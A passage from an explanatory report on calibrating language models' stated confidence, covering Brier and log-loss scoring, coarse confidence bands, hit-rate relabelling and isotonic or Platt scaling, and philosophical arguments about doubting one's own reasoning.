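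Rounding to multiples of five does little harm compared with choosing the wrong multiple. On the same spread of probabilities, rounding adds about 0.0002 to the Brier score. In Dai and Wang's counts, 55.8 percent of Qwen3-30B's answers were 100, and these were 29 points too high. They add a calibration loss of 0.558 × 0.29², or about 0.047, which is more than 200 times the loss from rounding.

### Near certainty, the choice of score matters

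Logarithmic loss, or log loss, is the other common strictly proper score. It is −ln p if the answer is correct and −ln(1 − p) if it is wrong. The two scores treat confident errors very differently:

| Stated level | Log-odds | Brier loss if wrong | Log loss if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 0.90 | 3.00 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 | infinite |

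The Brier loss cannot exceed 1, so an error costs only slightly more at 99 than at 95. Log loss has no upper limit, and a single wrong answer marked 100 makes a model's average infinite, however good its other reports are. (This also makes log loss risky as a training reward, a subject for a later section.)

Under log loss, the same overstatement therefore adds more expected loss near the top of the scale. Reporting 59% when the true probability is 50% raises the expected log loss by 0.016, while reporting 99% when it is 90% raises it by 0.144, about nine times as much. The expected Brier loss rises by 0.0081 in both cases. For small errors, the extra log loss is roughly (p − q)² / (2q(1 − q)), where p is the true probability and q is the reported one, and the denominator shrinks as q approaches 1.

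| What the model reports | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probabilities | 0.1667 | 0.500 |
| 61.25, 84.75 or 98.5 | 0.1710 | 0.514 |
| 50, 95 or 99 | 0.1819 | 0.562 |
| Always 75 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |

The model with three bad labels does no better on log loss, to three decimal places, than one that always writes 75. Nearly all the extra loss comes from the answers marked 95, of which 15 percent are wrong, and from those marked 50, which is too low. To minimize log loss with these three levels, a model should keep writing 50 until its probability reaches 78 percent, rather than 72.5 percent.

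The scale also leaves a wide gap between 50 and 95. In log-odds, that step is nearly twice the step from 95 to 99, and the middle level would have to be about 91 to make the steps even. A model limited to 50, 95 and 99 can distinguish the top two levels, which matters when the stakes are high, but it has no level for an answer with a 75 or 80 percent chance of being right.

### When a band is enough

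A user who only has to choose between accepting an answer and rejecting it does not need an exact probability. They need to know which side of a threshold it is on. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test rule that makes the threshold explicit. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability q of being right expects

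q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, which is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. Thresholds of 50, 95 and 99 percent imply penalties of 1, 19 and 99 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75 percent, but its formula gives 3.)

The penalty equals the odds at the threshold, so its logarithm is the log-odds. The gap between 50 and 95 therefore covers every user who considers a wrong answer more than 1 but less than 19 times as bad as a correct answer is good, which is probably a lot of users.

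Bands lose nothing if no band extends across the threshold. In the worked example the cut-offs are 72.5 and 97 percent, so a user with a threshold of 97 could do no better with exact probabilities. At a threshold of 90, where a wrong answer costs 9 points, the result depends on what the user knows about the labels:

- With exact probabilities, the user accepts the 20 percent of answers above 90 and earns 10 points per 100 questions.
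- With bands and their hit rates, the user accepts only the 99s, because the 95s are right less than 85 percent of the time. This earns about 5 points per 100 questions.
- A user who takes the labels literally accepts the 95s too, and loses about 21 points per 100 questions.

Here too, the wrong label does far more harm than the coarse band. Reading each label as the bottom of its band would avoid some of that harm. If 95 meant "at least 95 but below 99", as on some of the scales in the first section, the cut-offs would be 50, 95 and 99, and users with one of those thresholds could decide as well as if they had the exact probability. Rounding to the nearest label instead puts the cut-offs between the labels, where few users would expect them.

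Perez-Lebel and colleagues give an extreme example of confidence scores that are good enough for one decision but never equal the true probability of any case. Their classifier reports only 20 or 70 percent. It is calibrated, and its score is always on the same side of the decision threshold as the true probability, so its decisions are the best possible.

This stops working when people use the same confidence figure for different decisions. Foster and Hart note that every decision made under uncertainty generates a proper score. Waghmare and Ziegel cite Mark Schervish's theorem of the converse for yes-or-no outcomes, which states that a proper score is a weighted sum of losses from decisions at different thresholds. The Brier score gives every threshold t the same weight. Log loss gives it a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at 50 percent and 101 at 99 percent. This weighting also explains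 why log loss so heavily penalises 99 percent confidence in a false claim.

Even a single decision can involve many thresholds if the user has other evidence. In *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, Varshney and Varshney (2008) consider a referee who has seen a possible foul and also knows how often the player commits fouls. The player's record matters more when the referee's view was unclear, so the foul rate needed to justify a call changes from one incident to the next. A referee who sorts players into a few grades by how often they foul will sometimes make the wrong call because of the grading. Similarly, when a user combines a model's confidence with a search result or a second model's answer, the confidence needed to act depends on that other evidence, and reporting confidence in bands will sometimes lead to the wrong decision.

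### The case for bands

The usual defence of bands is that a model's estimate is noisy, so the difference between 92 and 93 percent means nothing. Suppose every answer has an 85 percent chance of being right, but noise makes the model report 75 percent half the time and 95 percent the other half. The noise adds 0.01 to the expected Brier loss, which a single band labelled 85 percent would remove.

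But relabelling both 75 and 95 as 85 would remove it too, without merging anything in advance. And two estimates rarely differ only because of noise. If answers estimated at 93 are right even slightly more often than answers estimated at 92, merging them discards information. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that sorting confidence scores into bins adds a grouping loss. Under the Brier score, this loss equals the variance of the merged hit rates, and other proper scores give a similar non-negative quantity. So once each level is reported as its own hit rate, merging levels can never improve the expected score. The tournament forecasts in the previous section show the same loss in practice.

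That argument assumes the hit rates are known. In practice, people have to estimate them from answers they have checked, which is a better reason to use bands. A hit rate of 85 percent has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points when measured on 100 answers and 11.3 points when measured on 10.

For the uniform spread from 50 to 100 percent, K bands of equal width give a grouping loss of 1/(48K²). If N checked answers divide equally among the bands, errors in the estimated labels add about K/(6N). More bands reduce the grouping loss but increase the loss from label errors, and the total is lowest when K is close to the cube root of N/4. The best number of bands is three with 100 checked answers, six with 1,000, and about 29 with 100,000.

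Three bands can therefore be the right choice for a user with little data who chooses sensible cut-offs and measures the hit rates. But the grouping is best left to the user, who can merge fine levels into bands but cannot recover them if the model reports only bands. The user can also keep the fine levels and fit one smooth curve to all of them, which needs less data than estimating a separate hit rate for each.

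Bands are also easier to read. A regular user could learn from experience how often a model is right when it reports the 95% band, but could not realistically learn this for 101 separate percentages. How much this helps depends on the reader, and the scores above do not measure it.

### Where to put the levels

If a model can report only a few confidence levels, some choices of levels are much better than others. Engineers call this problem quantization, which means replacing a continuous quantity with a limited set of values. *Optimal Bregman quantization* (Boutoille and Pagès, 2025) studies it for a family of losses that includes the extra Brier loss and the extra log loss. For every loss in this family, each level in an optimal set equals the mean of the values assigned to it, so an optimal set of confidence levels is always calibrated.

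The Lloyd-Max algorithm, the standard way to find the levels, alternates between replacing each level with the mean of its band and moving the cut-offs so that every probability goes to the level with the lowest loss. In the worked example, the first step changes the levels from 50, 95 and 99 to 61.25, 84.75 and 98.5, for a Brier score of 0.1710. The cut-offs then move to 73 and 91.6 percent. A true probability of 95, for example, is now closer to 98.5 than to 84.75. Replacing the levels with the means of the new bands lowers the score to 0.1699. Further rounds end at evenly spaced levels of 58.3, 75 and 91.7, with a score of 0.1690.

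Three well-placed levels add 0.0023 to the score from exact probabilities, compared with 0.0152 for 50, 95 and 99. With log loss, the best three levels for the same spread are about 60, 79 and 94. These are slightly higher than the first three because log loss penalizes errors near the top more, but both sets are far from 50, 95 and 99.

The algorithm does not always find the best levels. Boutoille and Pagès prove that only one set of levels satisfies both steps if the probabilities have a suitable single-peaked distribution, and the uniform distribution qualifies for both scores. A test that mixes very easy and very hard questions could produce two peaks, and the algorithm may then stop at a worse set. Varshney and Varshney recommend running it several times from different starting points.

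They also show that when the number of levels K is large, the loss is proportional to 1/K², so doubling the number of levels cuts the loss to a quarter. The levels should be closer together where probabilities are more common and small errors add more loss, with a density proportional to the cube root of the product of those two factors. Under the Brier score, a region where answers are eight times as common should have levels twice as close together. Under log loss, with probabilities spread uniformly, levels should be about three times as close together near 99 percent as near 50 percent.

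All of this requires knowing how the true probabilities are distributed, which changes with the questions. A designer who doesn't know the distribution can instead choose the levels that make the largest possible loss as small as possible, as *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) does. For true probabilities between 50 and 100 percent, the levels 50, 95 and 99 give a largest error of 22.5 percentage points, which occurs when the true probability is 72.5 percent. The levels 58.3, 75 and 91.7 reduce the largest error to 8.3 points.

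Foster and Hart show that good calibration under the Brier score guarantees good calibration under every bounded proper score, a class that excludes log loss. The remaining loss, which reflects how informative the groups are, has no such guarantee. In their example, two forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but one does at least as well as the other by the Brier score and worse by another proper score. The ranking of two well-labelled sets of bands can therefore change with the score, and the choice between them depends on the decisions people will use them for.

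The levels 50, 95 and 99 could be close to optimal for some questions. With cut-offs at 72.5 and 97 percent, they would be optimal only if the answers below 72.5 averaged 50 and those in the middle band averaged 95, which would require most of the middle band to have true probabilities near its top. A model might come close on a test where its answers are either very likely to be right or guesses between two options. On questions with many answers in the 60s, 70s and 80s, the same three levels would be a poor choice even if the model's true probabilities were known exactly.

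## Measured hit rates: turning a stated band into a calibrated probability

GPT-5.2 was right on 85 percent of the answers it marked 95, so a user with similar questions could read its 95 as 85. To relabel a band like this, the user has to check a sample of answers.

### Replacing each label with its hit rate

The basic procedure is to collect answers of known correctness, group them by stated confidence and work out the share of correct answers in each group. Suppose a user checks 400 answers from a model that writes six levels:

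| Stated level | Answers | Correct | Hit rate | With one right and one wrong answer added | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 11 | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| 80 | 40 | 30 | 75% | 74% | 71% |
| 90 | 120 | 84 | 70% | 70% | 71% |
| 95 | 180 | 153 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 98 | 3 | 3 | 100% | 80% | 95% |
| 99 | 37 | 35 | 95% | 92% | 95% |

The 98 band has only three answers, so its 100 percent hit rate means very little. A simple remedy, due to Laplace, is to add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every band. This lowers the 98 band to 4 out of 5, or 80 percent, and barely changes the large bands. But it pulls every estimate towards 50 percent, which is probably too low for a band near the top. If the two imaginary answers instead have the model's overall hit rate of 79 percent, the 98 band's estimate is 92 percent. With so few answers, the estimate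 depends mostly on what the user assumes beforehand.

The hit rates in the table are also out of order, since answers marked 80 were right more often than answers marked 90. This could easily be chance. Isotonic regression assumes that a higher stated level never means a lower hit rate, and merges neighbouring bands that break this rule. The 80 and 90 bands together have 114 correct answers out of 160, so both get 71 percent. The 98 and 99 bands have 38 out of 40, so both get 95 percent. If a merged band is out of order with its new neighbour, the method merges them too. The result has the lowest Brier score on the checked answers of any relabelling that keeps the order.

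Isotonic regression can still return exactly 0 or 100 percent, for example if every answer in the top band happens to be correct. A single later error would then make the log loss infinite. *Pinocchio* (2026) uses isotonic regression as a baseline and limits its output to between 1 and 99 percent.

A user can also fit a smooth curve to all the levels. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds of every stated confidence by the same number T. With T = 2, a stated 95 percent goes from log-odds of 2.94 to 1.47, which is 81 percent. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one constant and adds another:

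new log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b

The added constant matters for very overconfident models. Temperature scaling moves numbers towards 50 percent but never past it, so it cannot correct a model that always states more than 50 percent and is usually wrong. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven models with up to 14 billion parameters on school science questions (ARC-Challenge) and on TruthfulQA, fitting each correction to 200 checked answers. Gemma 3 1B got 25.5 percent of the science questions right and had an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE only to 0.262, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030 and isotonic regression to 0.028.

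Isotonic regression also did well in a wider study. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked three models how likely they were to solve each question, and compared each reply with the share of 100 attempts that succeeded. Isotonic regression lowered the average squared error in 20 of 21 combinations of model and test. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, a hard factual test, the error fell from 0.467 to 0.027. Much of that gain probably came from lowering every stated probability on a test where the model usually fails.

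Plain hit rates were less reliable in experiments by Zhao and colleagues, who fitted each correction on half of a model's ratings and tested it on the other half. On MMLU, replacing each rating with its group's hit rate raised Llama-3.2-3B's expected calibration error from 0.176 to 0.232, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.021. This is odd, because hit rates from one half should roughly hold in the other unless the groups are small. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) warns that per-group hit rates and isotonic regression both overfit on the small test sets common in software engineering.

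### How many checked answers the top bands need

The top bands need the most data because their errors are rare. Suppose answers labelled 99 percent are really right 95 percent of the time. A sample of 100 contains five errors on average, but the chance of seeing at most one is

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037

So about 4 percent of such samples would make the 99 label look right. This mistake is much more likely with smaller samples. If the true hit rate is 95 percent, a sample of 20 answers will be all correct 36 percent of the time.

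A user who accepts the label only if 100 answers contain at most one error has a 26 percent chance of rejecting a band that really is 99 percent correct. Keeping the chances of wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting the label both below 5 percent takes 181 answers, with up to four errors allowed. If the model writes 99 on 6 percent of its answers, the user needs about 3,000 answers to get 181 with that label. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the hit rate is at least 99 percent takes at least 299 answers, even if all of them are correct.

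Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, measured how much data different corrections need. Their model, Laya, is a classifier that returns a probability for each option, so the figures may not carry over exactly to stated confidence. Temperature scaling worked well with about 10 labelled examples per group of questions. Platt scaling needed about 20 to do comparably well, separate hit rates about 40, and isotonic regression about 80. With 320 examples per group, Platt scaling had the lowest error.

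Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a correction has worked. In simulations by Khan and Misri, a perfectly calibrated classifier could by chance show an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.05 on 681 examples and about 0.20 on 25.

Easy questions need larger samples too. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) corrected the token probabilities of five open models on maths problems. Fifty examples helped considerably, but the two easier tests needed more examples than the hard one for a stable improvement. A small random sample of easy problems contains few confident errors, so it gives a poor estimate of how overconfident the model is. They suggest including more wrong answers in the sample. The user would then have to weight the answers to correct for the extra errors, or the measured hit rates would be too low.

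Some users need a guarantee more than an estimate. For each possible cut-off, Shen computed an upper limit on the error rate among accepted answers, adjusted because the cut-off was chosen from the same data. With 200 checked answers and a maximum error rate of 20 percent, only 3 of 22 combinations of model and test had an acceptable cut-off. With a maximum of 10 percent, none did, although the best model got only about 8 percent of the science questions wrong. The sample was too small to rule out a rate above 10 percent, since 16 errors in 200 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 12 percent.

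### Averaging over the digits

Relabelling cannot give a model more levels than it writes. Merdjanovska and colleagues get more by using the probabilities of the digits that the model could have written. For a two-digit number, their formula is

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

where each sum runs over the digits d from 0 to 9. Suppose a model writes 95. For the tens digit it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2, so the first sum is 72 + 16 = 88. For the units digit it gave 5 a probability of 0.7, 0 a probability of 0.2 and 8 a probability of 0.1, so the second sum is 3.5 + 0 + 0.8 = 4.3. The result is 92.3 instead of 95.

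The formula wrongly treats the two digits as independent. The model computed the units probabilities after writing a 9, and they might have been different after an 8. An exact average would require a separate run for each possible tens digit, because the usual interfaces give probabilities only for the text the model wrote. The error is small if one tens digit is much more likely than the others. In the example, the 8 has a probability of 0.2, and the average units digit after an 8 can differ from the average after a 9 by at most 9, so the error is at most 1.8 points.

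On the four classification tests where Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 distinct confidence values, averaging over the digits produced between 630 and 2,227. To get at least 98 percent accuracy on SST-2, a user had to reject 28.1 percent of the answers using the averaged values, compared with 39.7 percent using the written values.

That comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage. With the written numbers, the next lower cut-off, which rejected 23.6 percent, missed the target by one error. The method still helps because users can choose a cut-off close to the one they need instead of choosing among widely spaced ones.

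Averaged over the four tests, the other measures improved modestly:

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Stepwise AUARC | ECE | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.661 | 0.713 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
| Average over digits | 0.670 | 0.736 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Mean of four written numbers | 0.678 | 0.734 | 0.238 | 6.8 |

Compute is measured relative to asking for the category alone. Digit averaging did about as well as sampling four replies and used a quarter of the compute. But the expected calibration error (ECE) hardly changed, because a finer number can be just as overconfident as a round one. The averaged values still need a correction, and because there are hundreds of them, the user has to fit a curve or use isotonic regression.

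The method also requires token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide. It assumes that the model writes each digit as a separate token. If a model writes "95" as one token, the user could average over whole numbers directly, which would also remove the independence problem.

### Hit rates of phrases

The same procedure works for words. In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) had seven models answer questions from seven datasets and add a phrase showing how confident they were. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" for 31 answers, of which 20 were right, a hit rate of 64.5 percent. With so few uses, the true rate could plausibly be from about 47 to 79 percent.

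Liu and colleagues measured each phrase's hit rate on one part of a dataset and used it as the confidence for answers in another part. The average ECE was 0.082, compared with 0.166 when the models stated numbers. Of the seven models, all but GPT-4o did better with the measured phrases. The stated numbers had no such correction, so this comparison doesn't show that words are better than numbers.

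When Liu and colleagues used hit rates from one dataset on another, the average ECE rose to 0.177. A phrase's hit rate mostly followed the model's accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. The order of the phrases also changed between datasets, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21, so a phrase that marked a model's better answers on one test could easily mark its worse ones on another. Isotonic regression would therefore be risky, because it needs the order to stay the same.

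The hit rates of GPT-4o's confidence phrases varied about half as much between datasets as those of Qwen2.5-7B's. More accurate models generally had more stable hit rates.

A phrase could have an unstable hit rate and still reflect the model's internal confidence consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* on 11 datasets with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They estimated internal confidence by sampling more replies to the same question and counting how many did not contradict the original statement. They then assigned each phrase the average of this figure over the sentences that contained it.

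The phrases tracked internal confidence fairly well within a dataset and less well across datasets. The average error was between 0.08 and 0.16 within a dataset, depending on the model, and between 0.12 and 0.29 across datasets. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Different phrases also had similar values, so the choice of phrase was a weak indicator of how confident the model was.

Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash seem to distinguish consistently between hedging and not hedging, but much less consistently between one hedge and another. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase, and with it included, the order of the phrases was much more stable than in the earlier study, with a rank correlation of at least 0.68 for most models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

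In the larger models, the phrase values formed several peaks, which Liu and Cohan interpret as distinct levels of uncertainty. This is only weak evidence for bands inside the models, because each value is an average over many sentences. A peak shows that several phrases have similar averages, but the confidence behind individual answers could still vary smoothly.

### Why a mapping can fail on another task

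A band's hit rate depends on the questions as well as on the model. Suppose a model writes 95 on 60 percent of its correct answers and 30 percent of its wrong ones. On a test where it gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, it marks 480 correct and 60 wrong answers 95, for a hit rate of 89 percent. On a harder test where it gets 400 right, it marks 240 correct and 180 wrong answers 95, and the hit rate falls to 57 percent. The model's habits are the same in both cases. In general,

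log-odds of the band's hit rate = log-odds of overall accuracy + ln(share of correct answers in the band / share of wrong answers in the band)

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier research offers ways to correct for this problem, known as label shift. If the last term stays the same, the user only has to measure the model's overall accuracy on the new task and shift every band's log-odds by the same amount. This takes far fewer checked answers than measuring every band again.

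Shen's results suggest that changes in accuracy cause much of the trouble. The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 percent for every model on both tests, while accuracy ranged from 22 to 92 percent. Shen chose cut-offs meant to keep errors below 20 percent on the science questions. With the same cut-offs on TruthfulQA, all five tested models exceeded that limit, and Llama 3.1 8B got almost half of its accepted answers wrong.

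But the last term can change too. Gemma 3 12B's stated confidence barely separated right from wrong answers on the science questions (AUROC 0.51) but separated them moderately on TruthfulQA (0.64), so correcting for accuracy alone would not be enough in this case.

Maps from token probabilities have the same weakness. Ma and colleagues fitted one isotonic regression map for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, where the model was right 82 percent of the time, and another on GSMHard, where it was right 35 percent of the time. The GSM8K map lowered ECE on GSMHard from 0.62 to about 0.41, which is still poor. The GSMHard map raised ECE on GSM8K from 0.17 to about 0.36 because it assigned low probabilities to answers that were mostly right. Using another model's map could increase the error even more. A map fitted to Qwen3-4B on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on the same test by 0.46.

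*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that a method trained on token probabilities from one maths dataset did worse on another than the raw probabilities did. Users should therefore measure hit rates on their own questions, with the model and prompt they use, and measure again when any of these changes.

### Right and wrong answers in the same band

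In the table of 400 answers, the 95 band contains 153 correct answers and 27 wrong ones. Relabelling gives all 180 answers the same confidence of 85 percent, which is accurate for the group but doesn't help the user find the 27 errors.

Relabelling doesn't improve the choice between bands either. Shen proves that a strictly increasing relabelling leaves the possible sets of accepted answers unchanged. If 95 becomes 85, a user who accepted everything from 95 upwards can accept the same answers by lowering the cut-off to 85. AUROC therefore stays the same. Isotonic regression can remove useful cut-offs by merging bands. In Shen's tests, it reduced an average of 20 levels to about 5, and sometimes to one.

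To separate answers within a band, the user needs information that the written number lacks. Averaging over the digits supplies some, and the token probability of the answer may supply more. *Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito and colleagues, 2024) reports an average rank correlation of only 0.42 between GPT-4's stated certainty and its token probabilities, the highest of the models tested. Because the two measures are only partly correlated, combining them could help. One of the baselines in *Pinocchio* is a similar combination, a logistic regression on stated confidence and response length.

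Taking account of a question's subject can also help calibrate confidence. Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and measured confidence by how well its repeated answers agreed. Confidence was close to the hit rate overall and satisfactory for Americans and French people, but very far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. They then corrected confidence separately for each group, which improved the Brier score and reduced the grouping loss. Unlike a single relabelling, this can change how answers rank by confidence and so improve discrimination.

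Khan and Misri found a similar problem with Laya. Its confidence was 22 points too high on questions with twelve options and 5 points too low on those with three to five, and the errors partly cancelled in the overall figure. A single temperature for all questions raised the overall ECE from 0.073 to 0.173. With a separate temperature for each group, the average ECE of the groups fell from 0.143 to 0.073.

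Splitting answers into smaller groups means more answers must be checked in total, especially near the top of the scale. If the user divided the 37 answers marked 99 equally among four subjects, each subject would have about nine. Even a band that is right only 95 percent of the time would have all nine correct in 63 percent of samples.

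## Arguments: should doubt about the reasoning change the reported number

A measured hit rate describes a group of answers, but a model can also have grounds to doubt its reasoning for one answer. It may have skipped a step in a long calculation or relied on a search result it could not confirm. Lowering the stated percentage seems natural, though the percentage may already include the doubt, and philosophers disagree about whether a careful thinker should become less confident in a conclusion for such reasons.

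### The soundness formula

The usual formula for this problem comes from research on disasters. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that this figure is the probability of a catastrophe given that the report's argument is sound. Among a billion arguments that look sound, many would have hidden flaws, so the reader's own estimate may have to be much higher.

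For a model's answer, the same reasoning gives

P(correct) = r × c + (1 − r) × b

where r is the chance that the reasoning is sound, c is the chance that the answer is correct if it is, and b is the chance that the answer is correct anyway if it is not. In the terms of the first section, r is reasoning confidence and P(correct) is answer confidence. The formula follows directly from the rules of probability, so the difficulty lies in estimating its inputs.

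Suppose a model would be 99.9 percent sure if it took its reasoning for granted, and there is a 95 percent chance that the reasoning is sound. The result depends heavily on b:

| Chance of being right if the reasoning is unsound (b) | P(correct) | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (a blind guess among four options) | 96.2% | 1 in 26 |
| 50% | 97.4% | 1 in 39 |
| 90% | 99.4% | 1 in 168 |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

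If b is 50 percent, about 96 percent of the remaining chance of error comes from unsound reasoning. Making the argument more conclusive hardly helps, since even c = 100 percent would raise the result to only 97.5 percent. To report 99 percent, the model would need to be at least 98.2 percent sure that its reasoning was sound.

A flawed argument often reaches the right answer. The mistake may be in a step that didn't matter, or the model may have memorized the answer and produced reasoning to fit it. So b varies between tasks, and researchers can estimate it by collecting answers with faulty reasoning and measuring the fraction that are correct.

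Doubt about the reasoning matters much less in the middle of the scale. If c is 70 percent instead of 99.9, with r at 95 and b at 50, the result is 69 percent. Ord and colleagues make the same point about disasters. In their example, a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same kind of correction would barely change an estimate of 10 percent.

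### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful work contains serious mistakes. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large biomedical database. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Even that is a lower bound on the share of flawed papers, because many are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 percent of the statistical results had errors, mostly from rounding and copying. In hospitals, where mistakes can be fatal, about 1 to 2 percent of drug administrations involved a wrong dose.

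These rates apply to people, and a language model's could be higher or lower. The useful part for models is how Ord and colleagues break the problem down. An argument is sound only if its background theory is adequate, the model of the situation built on that theory is adequate, and the calculations are correct. They treat calculation errors as independent of the rest, which gives

r = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculations correct)

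For a word problem in physics, these would be the choice of physical law, the equations that represent the problem, and the arithmetic. With probabilities of 99, 98 and 98 percent, r is about 95 percent. Checking the arithmetic with a calculator can raise the last figure to nearly 100, but it doesn't show whether the model chose the right law.

According to Ord and colleagues, a second, independent argument reduces the doubt even though it could also be flawed, because the chance that both are flawed is lower than the chance that either one is. If each has a 5 percent chance of being unsound, the chance that both are is 0.25 percent. But a model that solves the same problem twice may not produce independent arguments, because it may misread the question the same way both times.

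### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, applied the same idea to everyday claims. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. That number is the confidence inside the argument. Anyone relying on the model should have lower confidence outside the argument, because programmers write bugs and staff mix up candidates more often than once in a billion times.

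One objection is that a flaw could just as easily have made the model's figure too low. Alexander replies that only strong information can move an estimate far from its starting point. If the model turns out to be broken, that information is lost and the estimate moves back towards the starting point, which he takes to be 50 percent. This starting point is b in the formula. Doubt therefore lowers a confidence of 99 percent if b is 50 percent, but would raise a confidence of 60 percent if b were 80 percent.

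Very small and very large probabilities are not wrong in themselves, and doubt about the reasoning behind them should not always change them. For example, someone who gives Bob a one in a billion chance of winning a lottery with a billion players may misunderstand how the lottery works. But that person has no reason to think the misunderstanding favours Bob over anyone else, so the estimate should be the same whether the reasoning is right or wrong.

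Alexander also shows that the chance that an argument is unsound limits how far it can change a probability. Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider, some people worried that it could produce black holes that would destroy the Earth. Others replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions countless times without harm, and put the risk as low as 1 in 10²⁵. But if the cosmic-ray argument has a 99 percent chance of being sound, it can reduce the probability of disaster by a factor of at most 100. The argument did turn out to have a possible gap, because black holes from cosmic rays might move fast enough to pass through the Earth, while those from the collider might not. The physicists who examined the risk then reached the same reassuring conclusion with a more complicated argument about white dwarf stars.

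Shortly before the 2016 US presidential election, Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* explained why the site gave Hillary Clinton a 98–99 percent chance of winning. It added that a more conservative assumption would give about 95 percent, and that win probabilities above 90 percent are hard to estimate. The rival site FiveThirtyEight gave her 60 to 70 percent, and she lost.

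With c at 98.5 and b at 50, a 7 percent chance that the model was unsound lowers the result to 95, but lowering it to 65 would take a 69 percent chance. General doubt about models therefore cannot explain most of the gap between the two sites, which must have come from different assumptions about the election itself. Similarly, if a language model writes 99 and is right 70 percent of the time, a small allowance for faulty reasoning won't correct its overconfidence.

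### The case for lowering confidence

Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own thinking higher-order evidence. The best-known example is from David Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). A doctor diagnoses a patient. A nurse then points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The doctor knows that people this tired make mistakes, and so becomes less confident in the diagnosis.

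This seems clearly right, but it is hard to explain. The doctor's fatigue has nothing to do with what is wrong with the patient. A well-rested colleague who independently reached the same diagnosis from the same chart would have no reason to become less sure on learning that the doctor was tired. So the nurse's remark gives the doctor a reason to doubt that he has correctly judged the link between the symptoms and the disease, but it does not weaken the link itself.

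The doctor also cannot dismiss the remark by going over the same reasoning and finding it convincing, because a tired person's bad reasoning would seem convincing to him too. Christensen concludes that the doctor has to set the original reasoning aside, at least partly, when deciding how far to trust it. Similarly, if a language model tends to overlook its own errors, rereading its chain of reasoning and finding no error is weak evidence that the reasoning is sound.

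Roger White discussed a precise version of this idea in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009). Under what he calls the calibration rule, a person's confidence in a conclusion should match how reliable they expected to be before reaching it. A doctor who expects to be right in 80 percent of similar cases should be 80 percent confident in the diagnosis, much as people trust a thermometer according to its record. Replacing a model's stated confidence of 95 percent with its measured hit rate of 85 percent treats the model the same way.

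### The case against

Under the calibration rule, good and bad reasoning can justify the same confidence. Suppose two doctors expect to be 80 percent reliable and read the same chart, which strongly supports appendicitis. One correctly diagnoses appendicitis, and the other misreads the chart and diagnoses a kidney stone. Under the rule, each should be 80 percent confident in their diagnosis. But the chart is evidence against a kidney stone, and it seems wrong that misreading it could make 80 percent confidence in a kidney stone reasonable.

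Paulina Sliwa and Sophie Horowitz respond to this problem in *Respecting All the Evidence* (2015). They still tie confidence to expected reliability, but they apply it to the conclusion the evidence favours instead of the one the person drew. Both doctors should then be 80 percent confident in appendicitis. This is a better account of what the evidence supports, but it doesn't help the second doctor, who doesn't know that the chart favours appendicitis. A model also couldn't follow it just by looking up how often its answers were right when it gave the number it was about to write.

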